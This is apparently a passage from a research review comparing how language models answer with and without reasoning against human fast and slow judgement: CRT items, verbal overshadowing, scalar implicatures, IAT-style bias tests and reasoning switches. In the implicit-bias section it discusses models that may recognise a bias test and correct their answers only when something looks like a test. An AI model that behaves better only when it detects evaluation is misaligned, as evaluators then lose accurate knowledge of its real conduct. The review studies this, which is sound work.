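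*Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* used the same procedure with two tests of inhibition, the Stroop and flanker tasks, and again found that people whose final answer was correct had often already given that answer under time pressure. An evaluator could therefore compare a model's direct and reasoned answers with people's time-pressured and final answers on those tasks too.

### Does the test still separate models?

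In 2023 the CRT clearly distinguished GPT-3 from ChatGPT-4. It is now so easy for the strongest models that accuracy scores don't distinguish them from each other.

Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, asked models to answer eight CRT questions while playing 471 people, some of whom were supposed to be unreflective. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking off, answered every question correctly for every person in all four of its runs. Its replies may have included some working, so they were not necessarily direct answers. Real people gave the intuitive wrong answer 41 per cent of the time on the four questions the researchers newly assembled.

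Other models gave intuitive answers to those four questions at rates of about 26 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 16 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro, set to a high level of reasoning. But a model that says "10 cents" while playing a careless person may be doing what the evaluator asked. These differences show how the models play a role, not how well they can solve the problems.

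The classic questions have also become less useful for testing people. Between 41 and 75 per cent of Weatherhead and colleagues' participants had already seen each question in the established version of the test. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) argues that psychologists need a short measure with less familiar questions. Human and model scores on the original three items are therefore both doubtful grounds for a comparison, whether or not the model reasons.

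Models still differ widely on altered problems. In Fascendini and colleagues' study, accuracy across both kinds of riddle ranged from 58.5 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reasoning does not necessarily stop models from relying on familiar questions. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o1 solved 98 per cent of a set of elementary school problems but only 30 per cent after small changes to them. Newer reasoning models may do much better, but evaluators can only find out by testing them on both the original and altered versions.

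## Can reasoning worsen or change judgements that people make without deliberation?

Reasoning can worsen some judgements and change others. People do worse on some tests when they put their thoughts into words, and models often do worse on those tests when they reason first. Reasoning also changes how models interpret everyday words such as "some" and "or", which have more than one acceptable reading. Letting a model reason therefore doesn't always produce its best performance.

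### Tasks on which thinking harms people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this idea. They searched the psychology literature for tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate, sorted them into six types, and adapted one well-known study of each type for models. They then compared the models' direct answers with their answers after a chain of thought.

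They expected a human result to carry over to models under two conditions:

1. Deliberation makes people worse at the task.
2. Whatever causes the problem in people also applies to models.

For example, if people do badly because words describe faces poorly, a model that describes faces in words should do badly too. But if people do badly because they forget most of what they read, a model with the whole text in its prompt should not have that problem.

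### An artificial grammar

In an artificial grammar task, people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. They can often do this without being able to state them. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to verbalise did worse, though not every study finds that looking for explicit rules is harmful.

The rules work like a map of points joined by lettered arrows, and every route from start to finish spells a valid string. In a very simple grammar, for example, a string starts with T, continues with any number of Ps and ends with S, so TS and TPPS are valid but TPTS is not.

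Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. For each one, the model saw 15 valid strings and judged 44 new ones. Half of the new strings were valid, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The invalid strings differed from valid ones by a single letter.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 points |
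| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | −6.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 points |

Three other Llama models fell by about 2 points each. The small rise for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not statistically significant.

The study's most quoted figure is a 36.3-point gap between two models. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7 per cent on 440 of the problems, while GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0 per cent on the same problems. The researchers had to use a different model for the direct answers because o1-preview always reasons. The 23.1-point drop in GPT-4o's own score when it reasoned before answering is better evidence about the effect of reasoning.

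Reasoning also lowered scores on simpler grammars. Having GPT-4o explore several lines of reasoning raised its accuracy by only about 2 points over an ordinary chain of thought. Liu and colleagues suggest that language works well for expressing broad, simple patterns but much less well for complex ones like these.

### Faces and exceptions

*Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes the classic experiment on faces. People watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery, and half of them then described the robber. That half did worse than the others at picking the robber out of eight photographs, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

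The size of the effect depends on timing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that 31 laboratories repeated the experiment and found a drop of 4 percentage points when people described the face right after the video, compared with 22 to 25 points in the original experiments. With the original timing, the effect was close to its original size.

Liu and colleagues showed models a face and asked them to find the same person among five candidates. In each of the 500 problems, all the people shown matched on seven features, including age group, eye colour and hair length. All six models did worse with reasoning, although one drop was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0 to 51.2 per cent and Claude 3 Opus's from 44.0 to 29.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by far the most accurate model, fell only from 97.8 to 94.8.

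This test matches the human experiment only loosely. The models had no video to remember and no delay, so writing a description could not have damaged their memory of the face. The candidate faces also shared the features that people usually mention, which made an ordinary description nearly useless for telling them apart. *Let's talk about faces* provides a closer human comparison. Its participants did slightly worse at matching faces on a screen after describing faces to each other, though they may just have been tired.

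In the third task, the model had to learn which of two categories each of ten vehicles belonged to. It classified the vehicles one at a time, with feedback, and repeated the list until it got every vehicle right or had done 15 passes. One feature predicted the category 80 per cent of the time, and the remaining vehicles were exceptions. Each vehicle also had a unique colour, so a model could memorise which colour went with which category. People who have to explain the categories learn more slowly on this task, because they look for a general rule and the exceptions don't fit it.

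GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rose from 2.3 to 6.4 and Claude 3 Opus's from 2.4 to 5.5. With reasoning, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight vehicles correct out of ten, the score that the 80 per cent rule would give.

The earlier guesses and feedback stayed in the prompt, so after one pass the model could look up every answer. Reasoning may help on the flanker task because it turns the problem into a lookup, but here it seems to have led models away from a lookup they could already do.

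### Where models did not follow people

Reasoning did not consistently hurt models on the other three tasks.

People become worse at noticing that two statements conflict if they first have to explain how both could be true. An example is the pair "If A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". With reasoning, GPT-4o improved from between 51 and 53 per cent to about 94 per cent on two large sets of these problems. Liu and colleagues point out that models have seen a great deal of formal logic in training, while most people have not studied it. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by about 5 percentage points on the same two sets, and Claude 3 Opus fell by 4 and 7.5.

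In the cup-tilting task, participants work out how much water one cup needs so that, when tilted, its water reaches the rim at the same angle as another cup's. People do better when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words. Guessing among the four options would give a score of 25 per cent. Models scored between 31 and 42 per cent with or without reasoning, and none of the differences was significant. The researchers attribute this to models having no experience of movement to draw on.

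In the original apartment-choice experiment, people saw 48 statements about four apartments for one second each. They chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating. Liu and colleagues gave models 80 statements about each apartment, all of which stayed in the prompt. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 10 to 14 points, depending on how much better the best apartment was. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with reasoning, because it often deliberated without giving an answer.

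These explanations are sensible, but evaluators have a lot of freedom to decide whether a human limitation applies to models. The cup task could just as easily have been classed as something that words describe badly, in which case reasoning should have hurt performance. To account for the contradiction task, Liu and colleagues add that a model must do reasonably well when answering directly before reasoning can make it worse. They also acknowledge that adapting the tasks may have removed the human effect. For example, choosing an apartment from a list you can reread is very different from choosing one from memory.

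In a stronger test, researchers would predict the direction of the effect on new tasks before running any models. The study shows convincingly that reasoning can lower scores, but its evidence that we can use human results to predict when this will happen is weaker.

### Newer models

Liu and colleagues tested only models from 2024, and nobody seems to have rerun the six tasks on current ones. The closest follow-up, Ma and Xu's *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3-mini on experiments with invented languages.

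In one experiment by Ma and Xu, GPT-4o and o3-mini saw 24 grammatical sentences and then judged 96 new ones, half of them grammatical. Neither model accepted an ungrammatical sentence, but GPT-4o accepted about 60 per cent of the grammatical ones, while o3-mini rejected nearly everything. GPT-4o therefore judged roughly 80 per cent of the sentences correctly and o3-mini roughly 50 per cent. When Ma and Xu asked about its method, o3-mini often replied that it had rejected any sentence that did not exactly match an example.

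In another experiment, o3-mini and GPT-4o chose plural endings for new nouns, and o3-mini's choices were closer to those of human adults. When five of the nine example nouns were regular, adults used the regular ending 65 per cent of the time, o3-mini 76 per cent and GPT-4o 42 per cent. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so neither result isolates the effect of reasoning.

Other studies have also found that reasoning can interfere with learning from examples. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, had models infer hidden rules in chess, poker, dice games and blackjack, and reasoning models often did worse than ordinary ones. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that reasoning models used 40 times as many tokens as ordinary models answering directly and did no better. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit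 Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the effect of reasoning on implicit association tests, which may depend on a similar kind of learning.

Reasoning still worsens performance on some tasks in vision models too. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 14 points on each of two tasks and lowered it by 8.9 and 7.4 points on two others. The average gain across all tasks was 0.9 points, so an overall score would have hidden nearly all the effects of reasoning.

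### What "some" means

Unlike these tasks, many everyday judgements about language have no right answer. If somebody says "Some boys play", listeners usually conclude that not all of them do. The sentence is still logically true if every boy plays, but a speaker who knew that would normally have said "all". Linguists call this conclusion a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" belong to a scale from weaker to stronger. Similarly, "tea or coffee" usually suggests "not both". The pragmatic reading of a sentence includes the implicature, and the literal reading leaves it out.

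Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied how reasoning affects these readings. They showed a model a sentence such as "Some boys play" and asked if the person saying it thinks that not all boys play. A model that answers "yes" has chosen the pragmatic reading, and one that answers "no" has chosen the literal reading. In the main comparisons they kept the model's weights fixed and changed only how much it reasoned. If $R$ is the share of pragmatic answers, the effect of reasoning is

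$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with reasoning}} - R_{\text{without reasoning}}$$

in percentage points. The table gives some of the results. GPT-5's figures compare its highest and lowest reasoning settings.

| Model | Change for "some" | Change for "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +16.9 | +4.4 |

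With reasoning, 30 of 40 open models interpreted "some", "or" or both significantly more literally. Four became less literal, and the remaining six showed no significant change or changed in only one answer format. The Qwen3-8B figure for "some" comes from a small set of items, with a margin of error from 16.7 to 41.0 points. On a set of 300 items, the drop was 37.7 points.

The effect of reasoning depends heavily on the answer format. In the yes/no format, reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more pragmatic about "some" by 21.2 points, but mostly by making it more likely to say "yes" to anything. When Kou and colleagues offered three options with no "yes" or "no", reasoning made it more literal. They tested DeepSeek-V4 only in the yes/no format, so its rise in pragmatic answers could also come from a greater tendency to say "yes".

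Qwen3-8B's answers also depended on the wording of the yes/no question, but it became 34.0 points more literal about "some" in the three-option format. That format asks whether "not all" follows from the sentence, which sounds more like a logic question and may encourage a literal answer. Still, 21 of the 24 models tested in that format became more literal about at least one of the two words.

Although reasoning made models more literal on some tests, it helped them understand implied meaning on others. In one test, somebody asks "Do you want a new challenge?" and the other person replies that they have been bored at work, which means yes. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on such indirect answers rose by 17.5 points with reasoning. *BrainBench* (2026) also found that extended reasoning helped with questions about what people mean in social situations, but hurt performance on some trick questions and questions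 about everyday physics.

### A little reasoning and a lot

Kou and colleagues also varied Qwen3-8B's reasoning budget. The next table shows the share of pragmatic answers at each budget, calculated by adding their reported changes to the model's rates without reasoning.

| Reasoning budget | "Some" read as "not all" | "Or" read as "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 37.4% |
| 128 tokens | 66.7% | 41.4% |
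| 512 tokens | 34.6% | 22.2% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Up to 8,192 tokens | 1.3% | 1.0% |

For "some", the pragmatic reading was 37.2 points more common with 128 reasoning tokens than with none, and 21.8 points less common with 1,024. If an evaluator tested only 128 tokens, reasoning would seem to make the model more pragmatic. It would seem to make the model less pragmatic at 1,024 tokens and to have little effect at 512.

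To find where the reading changes, the researchers cut off the model's reasoning at various points and made it answer. In 67.4 per cent of cases, Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer at some early point but finished with the literal one. The reasoning that Kou and colleagues print for similar sentences suggests why. In it, the model interprets "some" as "at least one" and reasons that if all members of a group do something, then some of them do.

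The rise at 128 tokens is probably smaller than 37 points. When Kou and colleagues stopped the model at that budget, they added a sentence about the user's limited time to its reasoning, which may have encouraged a quick, conversational answer. When they cut the reasoning at 128 tokens without adding the sentence, and used a larger set of items, the rise was 16.2 points. At 1,024 tokens, the sentence made little difference. Qwen3-32B showed no early rise, so the full up-and-down pattern doesn't apply to every model.

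Similar reversals occur on tests with right answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on questions about what other people believe, models did best with a moderate amount of reasoning. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) examined errors that a vision model made after reasoning and found that making it answer earlier could correct most of them. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Comparing one reasoning setting with none can therefore give the wrong answer about whether reasoning helps or hurts, as well as how much.

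### The same inference in people

In two studies, people made this inference less often when they were hurried or distracted. Kou and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bott and Noveck (2004) in which people judged sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals". Anyone who reads "some" as "some but not all" will reject this sentence, because all elephants are mammals. People who rejected such sentences took longer than people who accepted them, and people rejected them less often under a short deadline. De Neys and Schaeken (2007) found that people also rejected such sentences less often while holding something else in memory.

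People become more literal when they have less opportunity to think, whereas most of the models became more literal when they reasoned more. Only the first part of Qwen3-8B's curve resembles the human pattern.

But the human experiments compare hurried answers with ordinary ones. They don't show how people would answer after writing several paragraphs about whether "some" rules out "all", and people might well become more literal too. An evaluator's choice of which part of the model's curve to compare with people depends on how they convert tokens into time.

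Psychologists also disagree about what the human results mean. Some think the pragmatic reading takes effort, so people under pressure fall back on the literal one. Others think people draw the inference by default and cancel it when the context or a check of the literal meaning goes against it. Some experiments have found that listeners draw the inference immediately when the context makes the alternative word obvious, while others have found a delay. Children accept sentences like the one about elephants more often than adults do, but they choose the middle option when given a three-point scale. They apparently notice that the sentence is odd and tolerate it, so accepting it doesn't prove that somebody missed the inference.

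Kou and colleagues think their results fit the default-and-cancel view better, although they don't claim to have found the mechanism. Some of their advance predictions also failed. For example, they expected a combined measure covering several kinds of words to fall in Qwen3-14B, but it hardly changed.

A direct comparison with the human experiments is difficult because the models rarely reject the same kind of sentence. Even without reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave the literal answer to 96.7 per cent of sentences like the one about elephants, whereas between 54 and 100 per cent of adults reject them, depending on the study. In a test meant to imitate memory load, with reasoning off and 2,048 words of irrelevant text before each question, Qwen3-8B became more literal and Qwen3-14B more pragmatic.

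### A change of interpretation or a change in ability?

"Some boys play" can be read as allowing that all of them play, or as implying that some do not. Both readings are acceptable. Reasoning lowers Qwen3-8B's rate of pragmatic answers, which follow the second reading, from about 30 per cent to 1 per cent. This is a change in interpretation, and scoring it as a gain or a loss in ability requires deciding that one reading is correct, which the sentence alone does not justify.

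In Kou and colleagues' results on an existing test called ImplicatureX, whether reasoning appears to help or harm a model depends on which part of the test an evaluator reports. One part tests whether the model recognises a scalar implicature, such as "not all" from "some", and another tests whether it recognises that an implicature has been cancelled, as in "Some students passed. In fact, all of them did." Reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 100 to 65.2 per cent on the first part and raised it from 46.4 to 94.2 per cent on the second. A general reluctance to conclude "not all" could produce both results.

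An evaluator can still ask which condition is closer to human behaviour. If most people would read "some" as "not all", a model like Qwen3-8B responds more like them when it answers directly than when it reasons fully first. This similarity may matter in practice, because somebody who tells an assistant that "some of the tests failed" probably means that others passed.

Training can change a model's direct answers a lot, so they aren't a neutral starting point either. When answering without reasoning, the base version of OLMo-3, an open model, read "some" pragmatically 75.6 per cent of the time. After its developers trained it on written reasoning, the figure under the same condition was 39.7 per cent.

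Scoring makes more sense when the context makes the meaning clear. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker either has or has not checked every object before saying "some". A panel of annotators judged 24 of these and found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked everything and knew that "all" was true, and fine whenever the speaker had not checked everything. A good listener should therefore conclude "not all" much more often when the speaker has checked everything.

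Most of the models made little use of this information. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate of pragmatic answers differed by 4.2 points between the two cases. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, whose rate differed by 84.0 points at low reasoning effort and 62.5 at high effort. An evaluator can fairly treat that drop as evidence that more reasoning worsened the model's judgements, because its answers depended less on what the speaker knew.

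## What does reasoning do to measures of implicit bias?

On a word-association test based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), some models show much less bias when they use reasoning, while others hardly change. The drop is hard to interpret, partly because psychologists disagree about what the IAT measures in people and partly because the version for models leaves out response times.

### The test for people

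The implicit association test (IAT) is meant to measure how strongly a person associates groups with qualities, such as White and Black people with good and bad. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* (Pennington, Ploszajski and colleagues, 2023) used a typical version. Participants sorted faces and words as fast as they could with two keys. In one block of 40 trials, White faces shared a key with positive words, and Black faces shared the other key with negative words. Another block reversed these pairings. After a mistake, a red cross stayed on the screen until the participant pressed the right key.

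People are usually faster when the pairings match an association they already have. The two blocks work like congruent and incongruent trials, and the result is an interference score in response time, adjusted for how much the person's times vary. Leaving out some details of the standard calculation, it is

$$D = \frac{\text{mean time, incongruent} - \text{mean time, congruent}}{\text{standard deviation of all the times}}$$

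For example, someone who averages 700 milliseconds in the congruent block and 850 in the incongruent one, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 150/300 = 0.5. Without time pressure, most people could presumably sort everything correctly in both blocks.

Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test in 1998 to measure attitudes that people can't or won't report. Pennington and colleagues review the evidence against interpreting its scores this way. People can predict their own scores quite accurately and can fake them, and scores explain only 1 to 8 per cent of the variation in discrimination between groups.

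Schimmack (2021) argues in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* that there is no evidence that the Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures a separate, implicit kind of attitude. In one data set, race IAT scores correlated at 0.31 with people's own ratings of their attitudes, but at only 0.24 with another implicit measure. If the two implicit measures detected something that self-ratings miss, they should correlate more strongly with each other. Defenders of the test reply that "implicit" need not mean unconscious, because a person can know about an association and still be unable to keep it from affecting a quick response.

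Some psychologists think these associations mostly reflect patterns in a person's surroundings. Someone who often reads about male executives will link men with careers, whatever they believe about women. This view is the easiest to apply to language models, which learn from patterns in text.

### A version without response times

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the IAT into a written exercise called the LLM Word Association Test. The model gets two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a shuffled list of words, such as "salary", "wedding" and "office". It has to write one of the names after each word.

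The main study of how reasoning affects this test is *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, by Molly Apsel and Michael Jones. Their scoring rule adds two proportions and subtracts 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{career words given to Ben}}{\text{all career words}} + \frac{\text{family words given to Julia}}{\text{all family words}} - 1$$

If a model gives Ben 3 of the 7 career words and Julia 5 of the 7 family words, its score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.14. Scores range from −1, when every choice goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every choice follows it. A model that gives every word to Ben scores 7/7 + 0/7 − 1 = 0, so a zero doesn't always mean the model divided the words evenly. Bai and colleagues' original formula divides by the number of words each name received, which gives 3/5 + 5/9 − 1 = 0.16 for the same answers as in the first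 example.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. On an ordinary bias benchmark, GPT-4 had correctly chosen "not enough info" for 98 per cent of the questions that lacked the necessary information. But in one published answer to the word-association test, it wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones.

In a preprint of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) explained that they wanted to bypass the training that stops models from expressing open bias, much as the IAT bypasses deliberation in people. If the test works this way, a model that reasons first has a chance to apply that training before it answers.

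However, the test lacks correct answers as well as response times. Each item in the IAT has a correct key, and the association makes it harder to press. In this test, neither "Ben" nor "Julia" is the correct word to write after "salary", so the model doesn't have to suppress a habit to give a required response. A person who did this exercise on paper might follow the stereotype only because they saw no other way to divide the words. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly with human IAT scores.

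They also found that the scores predicted biased decisions, such as choosing who leads a workshop on management and who leads one on weddings. In GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of about 2.7 with each one-point increase in the score. But the model did both tasks in the same prompt, so its answers to the first may have influenced its answers to the second.

### How much reasoning lowered the scores

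Apsel and Jones used fifteen of the stereotypes that Bai and colleagues studied, covering race, gender, religion and health. They tested each one 50 times per model with reasoning and 50 times without. The table gives the average scores.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
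| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the best evidence that reasoning itself lowers the score, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The drop in the GPT row could also come from differences in training, since GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models.

We probably can't learn anything about reasoning from the Llama result. Llama had no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to its prompt. But they left in the instruction not to include any additional text, which may have stopped the model from writing any reasoning. Its scores with and without the added phrase were identical to three decimal places on six of the fifteen stereotypes.

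The result for Gemini is harder to dismiss. Reasoning cut its score for associating old age with unpleasant words from 0.868 to 0.104, so the setting evidently had an effect, but none of its other scores changed significantly. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, also found no significant reduction in medical stereotypes from DeepSeek-Chat to DeepSeek-Reasoner, although this was again a comparison between two models.

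Claude's average also exaggerates how even-handed it became, because negative scores for some stereotypes cancel out positive scores for others. With reasoning, its score for gender and power went from 0.703 to −0.247, so it now tended to give words like "confident" to women and "timid" to men. Its score for body weight went from −0.131 to −0.719, as it gave most of the pleasant words to "fat". If we ignore the signs, Claude's average distance from zero fell from 0.61 to 0.32, a reduction of 47 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the ordinary average.

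The effect of reasoning varied widely between stereotypes. Claude's score for gender and careers fell from 0.995 to 0.028, but its score for skin tone stayed at 0.998. Apsel and Jones suggest that "dark" and "light" have ordinary meanings unrelated to race, so the model may not treat the pairing as a stereotype. They offer the same explanation for "fat" and "thin", where the average across all the models hardly changed. But the GPT score for that pairing rose by 0.41, while Claude's fell by 0.59.

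### Why the scores fell

One possible explanation is that reasoning makes models rely less on associations learned from text. Apsel and Jones based this hypothesis partly on the artificial grammar results, in which reasoning made most models worse at using patterns from examples. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning should also weaken associations that have nothing to do with social groups.

Their second experiment tested this with words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear near positive or negative words. For example, people often write about things that "cause" damage or illness and "restore" peace or health. When Apsel and Jones asked models to rate the words directly, the ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly. On the word-association test, though, models without reasoning tended to put words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with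 unpleasant ones.

Reasoning did not significantly change this tendency for any model or for all of them together (p = .31), and the GPT and Claude scores rose slightly. The experiment was smaller than the first, with 200 runs in each condition instead of 3,000, so it could have missed a modest reduction. But a rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that a fall of more than about a quarter is unlikely, if the scores varied about equally in the two conditions. In the first experiment, the combined score fell by 39 per cent.

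This is good evidence against the idea that reasoning weakens all learned associations to a similar degree, but it does not show why the social ones changed. "Cause nightmares" and "provide joy" are ordinary phrases, so careful reasoning supports keeping those pairings, while it does not similarly support assigning "salary" to Ben.

Another explanation is that models recognise the exercise as a bias test once they start reasoning about it. Some direct evidence of this comes from another Claude model in a different test. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, found that the term "IAT" appeared in 16 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought but almost never in DeepSeek-R1's. A topic analysis found that 88 per cent of Claude's reasoning discussed how the task related to bias, compared with less than 4 per cent for the other models whose reasoning was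 available. Apsel and Jones did not analyse the reasoning in their own experiments, so they can't say how often this happened.

A third possibility is that safety training has taught models to avoid stereotypes, and reasoning gives them more opportunity to do so. Apsel and Jones favour an explanation of this kind. It would account for the result of the second experiment, because developers have no reason to train models not to associate "cause" with bad things. It could also account for the differences between companies' models, since each company trains its models differently.

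Claude's negative scores also suggest some kind of correction. Merely weakening an association should move the score toward zero, but not far past it. A model trying to avoid a stereotype could easily overcorrect, whether it had recognised a test or was applying a general rule.

The second experiment can't separate the effect of recognizing a bias test from the effect of safety training. The two may work together, since safety training could be why a model changes its answers when it recognizes the test. The difference matters mostly outside the test, because if models correct their answers only when something looks like a test, reasoning won't make them fairer when they help somebody choose between job applicants. Researchers could check this by putting the same stereotypes into ordinary requests and comparing the decisions with reasoning on and off.

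Reasoning doesn't always lead models away from stereotypes. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about age and technology whose correct answer was "Unknown". The model first considered that answer, but its reasoning then led it to a stereotyped one. On questions like this, where the text did not contain the answer, three reasoning models were less accurate than the ordinary models they were paired with. In the largest pair, the reasoning model was 91.7 per cent accurate and the ordinary one was 98.7 per cent accurate.

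But when the researchers made two of the reasoning models skip their reasoning, average accuracy fell by more than 10 points and bias increased. A model trained to reason may do badly without reasoning, so its direct answers may not reliably reflect its associations.

### When the reasoning is the measurement

Lee and Lai instead measured how much a model reasons. Their test, the RM-IAT, gives the model a rule such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", then asks which category a single name, such as Steve, belongs to. The incompatible condition reverses the pairings. The score is the difference in average reasoning tokens between the two conditions. In the paper's printed example, the model used 64 tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family".

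They ran ten such tests on five reasoning models, with 20 wordings of each question. In most of the tests, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B used more tokens when the rule went against the usual association. For o3-mini, the average increase was 53 per cent. All five models also used more tokens when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the effect is not limited to social groups.

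This test is closer to the human IAT than the word-association test is, because the rule determines a correct answer and the score reflects how much work it takes to reach it. The test counts reasoning tokens, so it can't be run without reasoning. An evaluator therefore can't object that reasoning contaminates the measure, as they might with Bai and colleagues' test, but they also can't use it to find out what the same model does when it answers directly.

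It is still doubtful that the RM-IAT measures automatic associations. People take the human IAT under instructions to hurry, whereas Lee and Lai let the models reason for as long as they needed. A model might write more about an incompatible rule because an association interferes, or because the rule is odd and the model checks its interpretation. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, reviews a wider dispute about whether reasoning length can be compared with human response times at all.

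Token counts can be a misleading measure of bias. On six tests involving race or gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the rule followed the stereotype. Being told to follow a stereotype probably prompted extra reasoning about whether to comply. It would be strange to conclude from the count that Claude associates careers more strongly with women than with men. Lee and Lai also attribute the pattern to safety mechanisms, although their analysis of the reasoning did not establish the cause.

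Refusals add to the problem. Claude refused 21 per cent of all requests, and 84 per cent of those refusals came when the rule followed the stereotype, whereas 85 per cent of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against it. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis because they were longer than other responses. Including them increased o3-mini's apparent racial bias.

Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, measure accuracy instead of counting tokens. The model sees a word such as "salary" and chooses between two pairs of categories. On congruent trials the pairs are "male and career" and "female and family", and on incongruent trials they are "female and career" and "male and family". For "salary", the correct choice is the pair that includes "career". Cohen and Kincaid first check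 whether each answer is valid, then calculate an interference score from only the valid answers, so refusals don't count as mistakes.

On the gender and career test, the interference score was 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5. The study used each model's default settings, under which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before answering and Claude Sonnet 4 normally doesn't. The ranking could therefore reflect differences in reasoning as much as differences in the models' associations. Unlike the RM-IAT, this test works with or without a chain of thought, so an evaluator could run it both ways on one model and measure the effect of reasoning directly.

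## Can a model's reasoning be limited as a deadline limits a person's?

An evaluator can limit how much a model writes before it answers, but this is not much like giving a person a deadline. Many models still reason in their replies after the evaluator switches reasoning off, and strong models can do some reasoning without writing anything. Nobody has found a general rate for converting tokens into seconds either, so an evaluator can't work out how many tokens would match the second or so a person spends on a Stroop trial.

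### Switching reasoning off

Dianqiao Lei and colleagues tested the off switch for reasoning in *Thinking Inertia*. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. Gemini 3 Flash has no off setting, and its lowest is "minimal". The tests included yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended mathematics problems.

They scored each reply in three ways:

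- **Answer only.** Does the reply contain anything besides the answer?
- **Relevance.** How similar in meaning is the text before the answer to the question? A reply with no such text scores zero.
- **Explicit inference.** Does that text contain at least one step of reasoning? GPT-5.5 judged this without knowing which model wrote the reply. A restatement of the question does not count, but one line of arithmetic does. Human annotators agreed with these judgements 98.8 per cent of the time.

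How well the switch worked depended mostly on the type of question. With thinking off, explicit inference appeared in about 5 per cent of yes/no replies, 46 per cent of multiple-choice replies and nearly all open-ended replies (99.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash).

The researchers then added an instruction to give the final answer without reasoning. Explicit inference almost disappeared from yes/no replies and fell to 5 per cent of multiple-choice ones, but 62 per cent of open-ended replies still contained it. In the five models with a true off setting, the share of open-ended replies that contained only an answer rose from near zero to about 40 per cent. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percentage points.

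Questions in different formats may also differ in difficulty, so Lei and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on the same mathematics questions rewritten in each format. When the questions were multiple-choice, the model gave only an answer, with no other text, to 10.5 per cent of them. That share rose to 62.5 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy, when the model only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct, and fell to zero when it had to produce the answer itself.

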